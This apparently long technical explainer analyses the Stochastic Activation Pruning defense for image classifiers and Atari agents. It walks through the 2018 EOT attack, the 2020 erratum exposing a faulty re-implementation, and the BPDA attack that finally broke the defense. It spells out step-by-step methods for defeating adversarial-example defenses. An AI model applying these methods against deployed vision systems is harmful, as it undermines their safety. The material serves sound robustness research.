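Most of these methods did worse than the unpruned network at most bounds, and none came close to SAP. The two weight-pruning schemes are the most informative. Fixed weight pruning removes connections, but this does not stop an attacker's change from spreading through the network, because the change passes through the remaining weights. Random weight pruning uses SAP's sampling formula and rescaling, yet it gave almost no protection. SAP's effect on the attack therefore depended on pruning activations, whose sizes change with every input.

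Pruning activations may make a classifier harder to fool, or it may only disturb the gradient more than the other schemes do. Dhillon and colleagues attacked each scheme through its own averaged gradient, so a scheme that disturbed the gradient more would have scored better even if it were no more robust. Their comparison therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, but the transfer result for SAP favors gradient disturbance.

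### Adding SAP to adversarial training

Dhillon and colleagues also adversarially trained another ResNet-20 on a mixture of 80% unaltered and 20% adversarial images. They made the adversarial images at λ = 2, using the network from the end of the previous pass through the data. The trained network was 75.0% accurate on unaltered images, lower than SAP-100, but its accuracy fell slowly under FGSM, to 72.9% at λ = 1, 70.9% at λ = 2 and 67.5% at λ = 4.

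Under the one-step attack, SAP-100 alone was more accurate than the adversarially trained network at λ = 1 and slightly more accurate at λ = 2. The lead at λ = 2 is fragile, because the transferred two-step examples reduced SAP-100's accuracy to 67.0%, although the adversarially trained network was not tested against a comparable attack.

They then added SAP-100 to the adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to 74.1%, and the two versions performed similarly at small bounds. At larger bounds, the version with SAP was more accurate, by 7.8 points at λ = 16 and 7.9 points at λ = 32. Dhillon and colleagues concluded that the combination "yields additive benefits."

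"Additive" does not describe these results well, because SAP's effect on the ordinary network did not carry over to the adversarially trained one. On the ordinary network, SAP helped at λ = 1, 2 and 4 and hurt at λ = 16. On the adversarially trained network, it made little difference at small bounds and helped at λ = 16. The paper does not explain this reversal. The gains on the adversarially trained network also come at very large bounds. λ = 16 is eight times the bound used in training and twice the ε = 0.031 at which later researchers attacked SAP.

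The tests may overstate the robustness of both networks. Tramèr and colleagues showed that training on one-step examples can produce a network with misleading gradients, which resists one-step attacks but remains vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Dhillon and colleagues appear to have used FGSM for both training and testing, so the slow decline from 75.0% to 67.5% is weak evidence of robustness. Adding SAP also made the attacker's gradient noisier, so some of the 7.8 points may come from a weaker attack.

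### Confidence

The authors also tested calibration, or how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and a plot of its accuracy against its confidence is a straight line. The unpruned network's plot was not straight at any λ above zero. The plots for SAP-100, the adversarially trained network and the combination of the two were similar and nearly straight up to λ = 4. At higher λ, the combination stayed closest to a straight line.

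The calibration results support SAP less than they seem to. A successful attack makes a classifier confidently wrong, which ruins its calibration, while a failed attack leaves calibration mostly intact. The calibration plots used the same kind of attack as the accuracy tests, so any weakness in the attack improves both results. Averaging over random prunings also lowers a classifier's confidence whenever the prunings disagree about the label. Lower confidence can help a user decide when to distrust an answer, but it doesn't make the answer harder to change.

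### Atari games

In the second task, the network plays a game. It receives the last four screen images, estimates the long-run reward of each possible action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. An attacker alters the images slightly to make it choose badly. Dhillon and colleagues trained networks with Double DQN, a standard method for such games, then added SAP-100 to them. They reported the percentage change in score relative to the original network under the same λ, explaining that the units of reward are arbitrary.

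| Game | Change with SAP, no attack | Change with SAP, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | −12.2% | +10.4% |
| Asterix | −33.4% | +13.3% |
| BankHeist | −59.2% | +131.7% |
| BattleZone | −65.8% | −22.0% |
| BeamRider | −15.8% | +164.5% |
| Bowling | −4.5% | +3425.9% |

Without an attack, SAP lowered the score in every game, by more than half in two of them. These losses are much larger than on CIFAR-10, where SAP-100 lost about 7% of the original accuracy. Under attack at λ = 1, SAP raised the score in five of the six games. For λ = 2, 4 and 8, the paper gives results for only some of the games, and every reported result is a gain.

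The large gain for Bowling, 3425.9%, reveals little about how well SAP worked. It means that the player with SAP scored about 35 times as much as the original player under attack, but the paper doesn't give either score. The player with SAP would have scored 70.5 points if the original scored 2, but only 3.5 if the original scored 0.1. For comparison, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced Double DQN, lists Bowling scores of 23.1 for random play, 70.5 for its own trained player and 154.8 for a human. The same percentage gain could therefore come from a player that had fully recovered from the attack or from one that did far worse than random play.

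The table allows a rough estimate of the baseline. Without an attack, the player with SAP scored 95.5% as much as the original. If the attack did not raise the SAP player's score, the original player under attack had at most 95.5/35.3, or about 2.7%, of its normal score. For a player that normally scores 70.5, that is about 2 points. A drop this large is plausible, because *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that one-step attacks with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of λ = 1, often cut the scores of Atari players by half or more.

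When the baseline is that close to zero, percentage gains can be huge even in work unrelated to attacks or defenses. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared Double DQN with a new training method on 57 Atari games. In Bowling, Double DQN players averaged 1.1 points and those trained with the new method averaged 46.1, a gain of about 4,000%. This doesn't mean the new method is forty times better at Atari games in general.

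The 2015 paper on Double DQN avoids the problem by measuring each score against random play and human play:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{player} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

In Bowling, a gain of 3425.9% could mean a score of either 70.5 or 3.5. On a scale where random play gets 0% and play as good as the human's gets 100%, those scores are 36% and −15%.

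## How did the 2018 attack average gradients, and what did it report?

SAP was one of nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues tried to break. All nine came from papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below what its paper claimed.

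Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from the design of a defense, whether or not the designers intended it. Masking can also develop during training, as it did in the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

Athalye and colleagues sorted the seven defenses by what goes wrong with the gradient, and they placed SAP under "stochastic gradients." These defenses randomize either the network or its input image, so each backward pass gives the gradient for one random draw. With SAP, each draw is one pruned network, but the defender will use other pruned networks to label the finished image. An attacker who relies on a single draw may mostly follow noise. In the earlier example of a pixel whose gradient entry has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, one draw gives the wrong sign about 46% of the time.

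### Moving the gradient inside the average

As in the game-theoretic argument for SAP, the attacker's aim is to raise the loss averaged over all draws. Let P(s) be the probability of draw s, and let Jₛ(x) be the loss on image x when the classifier uses that draw. The average loss is

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_s[J_s(x)] = \sum_s P(s)\,J_s(x).$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and each P(s) is a fixed number that multiplies its term. This gives

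$$\nabla_x L(x) = \sum_s P(s)\,\nabla_x J_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_s[\nabla_x J_s(x)].$$

The identity is useful because a network like those in the SAP experiments has far too many possible draws for anyone to calculate L itself. The right-hand side is an average of ordinary gradients, each of which an attacker can compute with one backward pass. Athalye and other colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as expectation over transformation (EOT). The "transformation" is a random change to the input, such as resizing, but the same algebra covers randomness inside the network.

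The second formula treats P(s) as a constant, which assumes that the image has no influence on how likely each draw is. If it does have an influence, the product rule adds a second sum:

$$\nabla_x L(x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,\nabla_x J_s(x) + \sum_s J_s(x)\,\nabla_x P(s \mid x).$$

EOT leaves out the extra sum, which measures what the attacker gains by making harmful draws more likely. This assumes that the probabilities of the draws don't depend on the image, which is true of a defense that resizes images by a random amount chosen independently of the image. SAP violates the assumption because it calculates its probabilities from activations that change with the image.

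In practice the attacker estimates the average from k draws:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J_{s_i}(x).$$

When the assumption holds, this estimate is correct on average for any number of draws k, and its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√k. Averaging ten draws cuts the standard deviation to about a third of its single-draw value, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

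The attacker also has to decide what to average. Dhillon and colleagues average the loss in their game, while Athalye and colleagues state their identity for the classifier's output. This choice can affect which change to the image the attacker picks. Suppose one change lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.0001 in 40% of draws and leaves it at 0.9 in the rest. The average loss is about 3.7, but the average probability is 0.54, so a classifier that averages its outputs still gets the image right. A second change lowers the probability to 0.05 in every draw. Its average loss is lower, at 3.0, but with ten classes the averaged classifier is certain to be wrong. An attacker who maximized the average loss would therefore pick the first change and fail to fool the averaged classifier.

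### The attack on SAP

Against SAP, Athalye and colleagues combined this averaging with PGD:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Make a pruning draw, run the image forward through the pruned network, and compute the gradient with a backward pass through the same pruned network. Do this ten times, with a new draw each time.
3. Add up the ten gradients.
4. Take one PGD step with this sum in place of the gradient.
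5. Repeat from step 2 with the new image.

With M_s(θ) for the network pruned by draw s, one round of this is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x J(M_{s_i}(\theta), x^t, y)\Big)\Big).$$

The attack sums k = 10 gradients instead of taking their mean, the method used in EOT. This makes no difference because dividing by ten doesn't change any signs. Athalye and colleagues chose k = 10 because they found that it gave useful gradients.

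They ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations across their study, depending on how quickly an attack converged. With ten draws per step, that is 1,000 to 100,000 backward passes per image. At the speed Dhillon and colleagues reported, even 1,000 passes for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set would have taken about four and a half days on eight graphics processors. The attackers presumably had a faster implementation.

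### Dividing by almost zero

Averaging alone wasn't enough, because some of the gradients exploded. SAP divides each surviving activation by its chance of surviving, which is close to zero for a weak unit. If a unit survives once in 10,000 draws, SAP multiplies its activation by 10,000 when it does survive. This does little harm in the forward pass because the activation was tiny. But if the backward pass treats the survival chance as a constant, it multiplies the gradient at that unit by 10,000 as well. If it differentiates the survival chance too, it has to subtract two numbers of roughly that size, and rounding errors can exceed the small difference between them. Either way, one draw's gradient can outweigh the other nine in the sum.

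Rounding can even turn the survival chance into exactly zero. The formula for it contains 1 − p, where p is the unit's chance of being picked by one sample, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − p to 1 when p is below about 0.00000003. The early layers of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 have 16,384 units each, so this happens to any unit in them whose activation is less than about a two-thousandth of the layer's mean.

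In an early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues named gradient clipping and numerically stable calculations as remedies. Clipping caps large values, so the estimated mean is no longer correct on average. For example, a gradient of 10,000 that appears once in 10,000 draws adds 1 to the mean, and a cap of 10 reduces that contribution to 0.001. With only ten draws per step, however, the attacker would rarely have seen such a value.

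### The reported accuracy

Athalye and colleagues reported that this attack reduced SAP's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. They tried several levels of pruning and found similar robustness at each. The attacks were untargeted.

The 9% accuracy may mean that the version of SAP they attacked was slightly harder to fool than an undefended network. They reduced another of the nine defenses to 1% accuracy at the same bound and described that as no measurable improvement over a standard model. Any such advantage for SAP was gone at ε = 0.031.

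### Ten wrong answers out of ten

It isn't obvious what should count as a successful attack on a classifier that changes at random. A single pass can mislabel an unaltered image because the pruning removed something important. If one wrong label in ten passes were enough, the image from the earlier example, which a single pass gets wrong 30% of the time, would count as a successful attack 97% of the time with no attacker involved.

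Athalye and colleagues therefore also reported a result under a much stricter rule. They classified each adversarial example ten times and counted the attack as successful only if all ten labels were wrong. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

The rule requires ten wrong labels in a row, which is unlikely to happen by luck. An adversarial example that fools half of the possible pruned networks has about a one in a thousand chance of meeting it, one that fools 90% has a 35% chance, and one that fools 99% has a 90% chance. More than 90% of images were misclassified all ten times, so most of the adversarial examples must have fooled nearly every pruned network that SAP could have drawn.

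The 0% and "below 10%" figures are compatible. If the 0% came from one pass per image and was rounded down from, say, 0.4%, then up to 4% of images could have received at least one correct label in ten passes.

The same rule reduced the accuracy of a different randomized defense, which resizes and pads images by random amounts, to 0.0% at ε = 0.031. That defense chooses the amounts independently of the image, so the EOT identity holds for it. The result is only loosely comparable to the one for SAP because the test used ImageNet and a different network.

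A classifier that averages its outputs can be right even when all ten passes give wrong labels, because the passes can be wrong in different ways. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets a probability of 0.4 for "cat" in every pass. In half of the passes "dog" gets 0.5 and "frog" 0.1, and in the other half "dog" gets 0.1 and "frog" 0.5. Every pass mislabels the photograph, but the averages are 0.4 for "cat" and 0.3 for each of the others, so the averaged classifier is right. Dhillon and colleagues had specified an averaged classifier, so the ten-out-of-ten rule is strong evidence that an attack beat their defense only if the attack pushes most of the pruned networks toward the same wrong class.

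### What SAP's authors had already tried

Athalye and colleagues presented their attack as filling a gap in SAP's evaluation. They wrote that the SAP paper tested the defense only "by taking a single step in the gradient direction," and that a gradient computed from one random draw is ineffective. Neither criticism applies to the March 2018 version of the SAP paper, which includes an iterative attack and averages gradients over many draws.

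The dates may explain the mismatch. Athalye and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2018, a month before that version of the SAP paper. Their early version, in which they counted eight defenses instead of nine, already contains the sentence about a single step. They cited the copy of the SAP paper on the conference's review site, and the draft they read may not have contained the iterative attack. But they kept the sentence when they published their paper at the ICML conference in July.

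*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* overlooked SAP experiments that support its diagnosis. The warning signs it lists for masked gradients include one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. SAP's published results show both, although the one-step attack had the advantage of more draws per step.

The two teams' iterative attacks were also closely related:

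| | Dhillon and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning draws per step | 10 | 10 |
| Steps | 4 | 100 to 10,000 across the whole study |
| Accuracy of the network before adding SAP | 89.8% | 95% |
| Bound | ε = 0.0156 | ε = 0.015 |
| Reported accuracy under attack | 76.7% | 9% |

If noise had been the attacker's only problem, the number of steps could have explained much of the gap. With ten draws per step, the example pixel moves in the useful direction 62% of the time. After four steps, it has made net progress in only about half of cases. After 100 steps, it has done so about 99% of the time, if its average gradient stays the same and the steps are small enough to keep it away from the bound. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the attack in the SAP paper was stopped too early.

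But the two columns also describe different code. Athalye and colleagues wrote and released their own version of every defense they studied. They listed four defenses whose authors had published complete source code, and SAP was not among them, although the SAP paper links to sample code. In the slides for their ICML talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) asked whether they had got everything right. They had reproduced the defenses' original results against the weak attacks first used, and had shown their findings to the defenses' authors. "It's possible we didn't," they added, and pointed to their public code.

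The 9%, 0% and "below 10%" figures all apply to the attackers' own re-implementation of SAP, which Dhillon and Carlini later found to be faulty. Reproducing the original result against a weak attack is a limited check on a re-implementation, because a copy less robust than the original can still look robust when the attack is poor.

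## What did the 2020 correction find, and which attack broke the real defense?

The attackers' copy of SAP labeled each image from a single pruned network instead of averaging the outputs of many. Dhillon, the SAP paper's first author, and Carlini, who co-wrote the attack paper, published the correction on September 30, 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack first appeared. In a footnote, Carlini takes sole responsibility for the mistake.

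### What the missing average did to the pruning

SAP-100 prunes so heavily that a single pass misclassifies many ordinary photographs. Dhillon and colleagues reported 83.3% accuracy on unaltered images, but they averaged outputs to get it, and without averaging the attackers' copy fell short of that figure. The attackers made up the difference by raising the sampling count r from one sample per unit in a layer to two, which kept accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%. The copy then matched the SAP paper's reported accuracy, but only because it pruned much less.

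The four-unit layer with activations 4, 2, 1 and 1 gives an idea of how much less. (This is only an illustration, since the layers in the experiments have thousands of units.) Scaling keeps each unit's mean at h, and the mean square of its output is h²/q, so the variance that pruning adds is

$$\frac{h^2}{q} - h^2 = \frac{h^2(1-q)}{q}.$$

| Activation | Chance of surviving, r = 4 | Variance, r = 4 | Chance of surviving, r = 8 | Variance, r = 8 |
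|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Doubling r from 4 to 8 cuts the total variance by a factor of 3.7, from about 5.75 to 1.55. The variance falls by more than half because doubling r squares each unit's chance of being missed. For the largest activation, this chance drops from 1 in 16 to 1 in 256.

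The same thing happens in a wide layer. Doubling r from the number of units raises the survival rate of a unit at the layer's mean activation from 63% to 86%, and again cuts its variance by a factor of about 3.7. The variance falls by a factor of about 8 for a unit at twice the mean, but only about 2 for a unit at a tenth of the mean. The copy therefore passed on the strongest activations almost unchanged and applied most of its randomness to the weak ones.

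Averaging reduces the noise in the final answer, not in each pass. If the example layer's output went straight to the final answer, averaging 100 passes would cut its variance from 5.75 to 0.0575, far below the copy's 1.55. The real defense can therefore give a steadier label than the copy even though each of its passes is noisier. An attacker who computes gradients from individual passes still has to handle that extra noise. By this rough measure, averaging 37 draws from the real defense leaves about as much noise as averaging ten from the copy.

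The copy also sampled differently from SAP, but this turned out to be harmless. SAP draws r samples from the whole layer, so a sample that goes to one unit can't go to another, and the counts are multinomial. The copy instead made a separate binomial draw for each unit, with r tries per unit. A unit's chance of surviving is 1 − (1 − p)ʳ either way, so its mean and variance are the same.

The copy differs from SAP in how much one unit's survival depends on another's. With r = 4 in the example layer, the two smallest activations survive together in 14.4% of SAP's draws and 17.1% of the copy's. The copy also prunes all four units about 0.7% of the time, which SAP can never do because its first sample always keeps one unit. In a layer with thousands of units, whether one unit survives depends very little on whether any other does.

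### The 2018 attack on the correct defense

Dhillon and Carlini then rebuilt the defense as its paper specified, with r equal to the number of units in each layer and outputs averaged over 100 forward passes. The 2018 attack, which averages gradients over pruning draws, had a targeted success rate below 50% against this version after more than 10,000 iterations.

The number of iterations matters because the iterative attack in the SAP paper may have stopped too early. More than 10,000 iterations is above the range that Athalye and colleagues used in their study. If ordinary noise had been the only obstacle, that many steps should have averaged most of it away, so something was probably also pushing the gradients in the wrong direction.

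Next, they tried a transfer attack. Adversarial examples made on the unpruned network reached a targeted success rate of 70% against SAP, higher than the rate on the same measure for the attack that computed gradients through the defense. The accuracies in the SAP paper also show that ignoring the defense worked better.

The 70% result also shows that the gradient-averaging attack, the first to fail, missed adversarial examples that existed. For at least 70% of the images, some change produced the chosen wrong label, but the attack found such a change for fewer than half. Its failure therefore can't be explained by SAP having removed most of the adversarial examples.

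Both figures are targeted success rates, so neither can be read as an accuracy, although the 70% rate does mean that accuracy on the attacked images was 30% or less. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why the literature mixes targeted and untargeted measures. People who propose attacks tend to report targeted results, since an attack that can force a particular label can also force an error. Untargeted results are more common from people who propose defenses, because a classifier that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

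A transfer success rate of 70% is high. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that even two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if they were trained from different random starting weights. They make an exception for cases where the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. SAP is such a case, because deleting the pruning step gives the attacker an unpruned network with exactly the same weights.

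Their paper contains a hint of this. It includes a defense that keeps only the k largest activations in each layer, which is similar to SAP but not random. As an exercise, they ask whether adversarial examples made on a version that prunes less would transfer to one that prunes more, "analogous to a prior attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning." They cite the 2018 attack, but that attack as published involved no transfer. The description fits the experiment in the erratum much better.

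### Computing outputs with one network and gradients with another

The transfer results had shown that the unpruned network's gradients were useful. The attack that finally worked combines these gradients with the pruned network's outputs, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from the 2018 paper.

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA for defenses with a component that has no usable gradient. One example is a defense that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.46 and 0.47 both become 0.5. Because small changes like this don't affect the rounded value, its derivative is zero, and so is the gradient from the backward pass. But rounding hardly alters the image, so an attacker can ignore it during the backward pass. The attacker classifies the rounded image, computes the gradient at 0.5, and applies it to the original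 pixel at 0.46.

More generally, suppose layer fⁱ of a network is hard to differentiate. The attacker finds a function g that gives similar outputs and has well-behaved derivatives, then uses fⁱ in the forward pass and g in the backward pass. The gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more iterations, but it can still produce an adversarial example.

Making the swap only in the backward pass is important. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the substitute in both directions, which amounts to attacking a different network and hoping the result transfers. This was completely ineffective against a defense that cleans up images with a generative model, whereas BPDA cut that defense's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. It was also many times less effective than BPDA against a defense that recodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros.

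The way "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" sorted defenses may partly explain why it didn't use BPDA on SAP in 2018. The paper presented BPDA as the remedy for missing or incorrect gradients and EOT as the remedy for random ones, and it put SAP in the random group. Once the pruning draw is fixed, SAP has an ordinary gradient, so no part of it obviously needed replacing. But the paper did combine the two techniques against defenses that were both random and non-differentiable, and a footnote points out that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even for a network that is already differentiable, which turned out to be true of SAP.

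### The repaired attack

With BPDA, one iteration of the attack on SAP goes as follows:

1. Make a pruning draw, run the current image forward through the pruned network, and compute the loss from its output.
2. Run the backward pass from that loss to the image through the unpruned network, as if no pruning had taken place.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction that this gradient indicates, staying within the perturbation bound.
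4. Go back to step 1 with the new image and a new draw.

The change is easiest to see in a single layer. In the forward pass, SAP multiplies each activation hⱼ by mⱼ, which is 1/qⱼ if the unit survives and 0 if it doesn't. Write zⱼ = mⱼhⱼ for the result. An ordinary backward pass that treats the survival chances as constants multiplies the gradient by the same factor:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_j} = m_j\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j}.$$

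BPDA replaces mⱼ with 1 on the backward pass. In the example layer with r = 4, if only the first two units survive, the ordinary backward pass multiplies the four gradient entries by 1.07, 1.46, 0 and 0. If only the second unit is dropped, the factors are 1.07, 0, 2.42 and 2.42. With BPDA, all four factors are 1 in both draws. The substitution suits SAP because the scaling gives mⱼ a mean of exactly 1. It also removes the huge factors that arise when a very unlikely unit survives, which had made the gradients explode in 2018.

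BPDA runs the forward pass through the pruned network and computes the gradient through the unpruned one. Because the backward pass starts from the pruned network's output, the attacker learns at every step how close the defense is to misclassifying the image and which wrong label has the highest score. A plain transfer attack uses the unpruned network for both passes and runs the defense only on the finished image, so the attacker gets none of this information during the search.

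Suppose there are three classes and the photograph shows a cat. After several attack steps, the unpruned network gives "cat" a probability of 0.02, "dog" 0.97 and "frog" 0.01, while a pruned network gives the same image 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The last layer of a classifier turns one score per class into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is the probability minus 1 for the correct class and the probability itself for every other class. The unpruned network's derivatives are −0.98, 0.97 and 0.01, so a transfer attacker keeps pushing the image toward "dog," which that network already predicts. The pruned network's derivatives are −0.40, 0.05 and 0.35. An attacker using BPDA starts the backward pass from these numbers and pushes the image toward "frog," the pruned network's most probable wrong class.

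Dhillon and Carlini report that the repaired attack reduced the accuracy of the correctly built defense to 0.1% (±0.05 percentage points) at ε = 0.031. Without an attack, the same classifier labels roughly 83% of images correctly. This classifier had everything the 2018 copy lacked, including the full amount of pruning and the averaging over 100 passes.

SAP therefore fails at this bound, with a corrected accuracy almost identical to the 0% reported in 2018. The 2018 experiment was still flawed, because it tested a different classifier and used an attack that was ineffective against the real one. Readers who accepted its result would have correctly concluded that SAP was broken, but they would have trusted gradient averaging too much as a way to break it.

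It is less clear how much of the success came from the pruned forward pass. The 70% for transfer is a targeted success rate and the 0.1% is an accuracy, so the two can't be compared directly. An untargeted transfer attack with as many iterations might also have left very little accuracy. The experiments with the other defenses from 2018 suggest that the forward pass can matter a great deal, but in those experiments, using the substitute for both the forward and backward passes gave a poor attack, whereas for SAP it already gave a good one.

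### When BPDA makes an attack worse

Another footnote in the erratum warns that BPDA often makes attacks worse. BPDA deliberately replaces a correct gradient with an incorrect one, which can only mislead the attack if the true gradient is usable. Later research on a different kind of defense shows how much this weakens an attack.

That research concerns purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Many recent versions use diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise. These defenses add random noise to the image and then remove it in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Computing a gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so many researchers tested such defenses with BPDA, leaving the cleaning out of the backward pass, and regarded it as the strongest attack available.

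Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared it with attacks that do differentiate through the cleaning. They differentiated through the whole process when memory allowed, and otherwise through a shortened version that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, nearly the same bound as in the SAP experiments. The first three defenses in the table clean images with diffusion or closely related models, and DISCO uses another kind of network.

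| Defense | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under gradients through the cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Testing DISCO with BPDA alone would have put its accuracy at 47%, but an attack using the gradient through the defense reduced it to zero. Against SAP, that kind of attack failed, while BPDA worked by skipping the defense when computing the gradient.

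Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the failures in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. BPDA relies on the defense being similar to its substitute. Blurring and JPEG compression change an image little, so "no change at all" is a fair approximation, but diffusion models make noticeable, structured changes even to an unaltered photograph. The researchers made adversarial examples using one diffusion purifier and tried them on others at ε = 4/255. With BPDA, the examples succeeded 77.6% and 81.8% of the time against two blurring filters and 54.2% against JPEG compression, but only 15.8% against DiffPure. Differentiating through the purifier instead raised success against DiffPure to 63.6%.

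The explanation doesn't account for all of their results. BPDA still succeeded 64.0% of the time against SSNI, which is also a diffusion purifier. The attack that differentiated through the purifier also beat BPDA against the filters and JPEG, although BPDA did less badly there.

SAP does not clearly meet the standard of similarity. In any single pass, it sets many of a layer's activations to zero and more than doubles others. It resembles the unpruned network only on average, and the ReLUs make even that resemblance approximate. The resemblance was evidently close enough for BPDA to work, but this would have been hard to predict with confidence. The 70% transfer rate was a clue, before anyone tried BPDA, that the unpruned network's gradients could help an attack on SAP.

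### How the error could have been caught

The SAP paper reports its sampling count, r, and the resulting accuracy. Dhillon and Carlini conclude that when a copy needs twice that r to reach the same accuracy, something else in the copy must be different and should be tracked down. Adjusting r until the accuracy matched removed the only visible symptom of the bug.

Carlini (2019) had made much the same complaint about other people's work in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, an unfinished draft about a project that had re-implemented many attacks and defenses to compare them. Among other things, he objected that the project had trained one defense for 20 passes through the data, when its inventors had used 83, without justifying the change. He concluded that researchers who reproduce earlier work must hold themselves to "an exceptionally high standard." The SAP copy,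 which also had an altered setting, was already public by then.

The draft also describes a check that would probably have exposed the problem with SAP. Carlini suspected that the project's version of FGSM was too weak, so he loaded the project's trained network into a different software library and confirmed that both copies gave the same label and confidence for every image. FGSM from an established library then fooled the network 61% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the project's own code. Dhillon and colleagues had put sample code for SAP online. If the attackers had run the same network through that code and through their own at the same r, the two accuracies on unaltered images should have differed because the attackers' code left out the averaging, provided the sample code included it.

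This kind of mistake is easy to miss in an attack. If the attacker's copy of a defense is accidentally weaker than the original, the attack succeeds and there is no obvious reason to keep looking, whereas a copy that is too strong makes the attack fail, which prompts the attacker to find out why. The 0% result was also expected, since most of the other defenses in the study had failed too.

The error reported in the erratum could be found only because Athalye and colleagues had made their code public. The published description of the 2018 attack gives no sign of a missing average or a doubled sampling count. Even with the code available, the correction took more than two years, and in the meantime other researchers reused the faulty copy in their own studies.

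*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a more recent dispute in which some of the code was missing. It reports an attack that exploited a bug in the published code of a defense called Sabre. Sabre's authors responded by adding a component that was not in their original paper, but this contained a second bug, and changing one line broke the defense again. They then said they had a fix for that too, but after six weeks they had neither released the code nor described the changes, so nobody outside the team could test it.

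## Why did gradients through the pruned network mislead the attacker?

Dhillon and Carlini explain only briefly why gradient averaging failed. They write that a network with SAP behaves much like the pretrained one, but its randomness makes it hard to optimize against. They report no measurements of what goes wrong. SAP's formulas yield a more detailed explanation, but it is derived from small examples, and the erratum's experiments don't test its parts separately. Most of the relevant experiments were done on other randomized networks.

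### Noise that grows with depth

Averaging a gradient over k pruning draws divides its noise by √k. How often the average has the correct sign depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of each gradient entry, which is its mean across draws divided by its standard deviation. If the ratio for one draw is 0.05 and the noise is roughly Gaussian, the average has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.05√k). That is 56% for 10 draws (the number used per step in 2018), 69% for 100 and 94% for 1,000, compared with 50% for guessing.

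The papers on SAP don't report this ratio, but there is reason to expect a low one. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over paths, each running from the pixel through one unit per layer to the loss. The backward pass multiplies a path's contribution by the pruning factor of every unit on it, which is 1/q if the unit survived and 0 if it didn't. Each factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1/q. For a path through L units with the same q, and with independent draws in each layer, the product of the factors has a mean of 1 and a variance of

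$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{L} - 1.$$

A ResNet-20 has 19 ReLU layers. If half the units in a layer are off and the others are equally active, each active unit has twice the layer's mean activation, and SAP-100 keeps it 86.5% of the time. Over 19 layers, the variance along a path through such units is about 15, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.26. For a path through units at the layer mean, the ratio is 0.013.

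The copy attacked in 2018 had twice the sampling count, so a unit at twice the mean survived 98.2% of the time, and the same path has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5. The number of gradient draws an attacker needs rises with the inverse square of that ratio, so by this estimate the real defense requires about 35 times as many draws as the copy. In a single layer, the variance at such a unit differs between the two by a factor of only about eight.

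This model is crude, because shortcut connections give a ResNet many shorter paths, and a pixel's gradient sums over a great number of paths whose noise and signals both partly cancel. But it suggests how ten draws per step could be plenty against the copy and far too few against SAP.

### Measurements on other noisy networks

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied this problem for randomized classifiers in general. The attacker computes a change δ using one set of random draws, and the classifier labels the result using another. For a classifier whose scores are linear in the input, they proved that the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong class c,

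$$\frac{f_y(x) - f_c(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x (f_y(x) - f_c(x)) \rVert \, \cos\alpha_c} > \lVert \delta \rVert .$$

Here f_y is the score of the correct class, and α_c is the angle between δ and the direction that most quickly closes the gap between f_y and the score of class c. All these quantities except δ belong to the classifier drawn to label the input. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, moving further along δ never produces class c. At 60 degrees, the attacker has to move twice the shortest distance.

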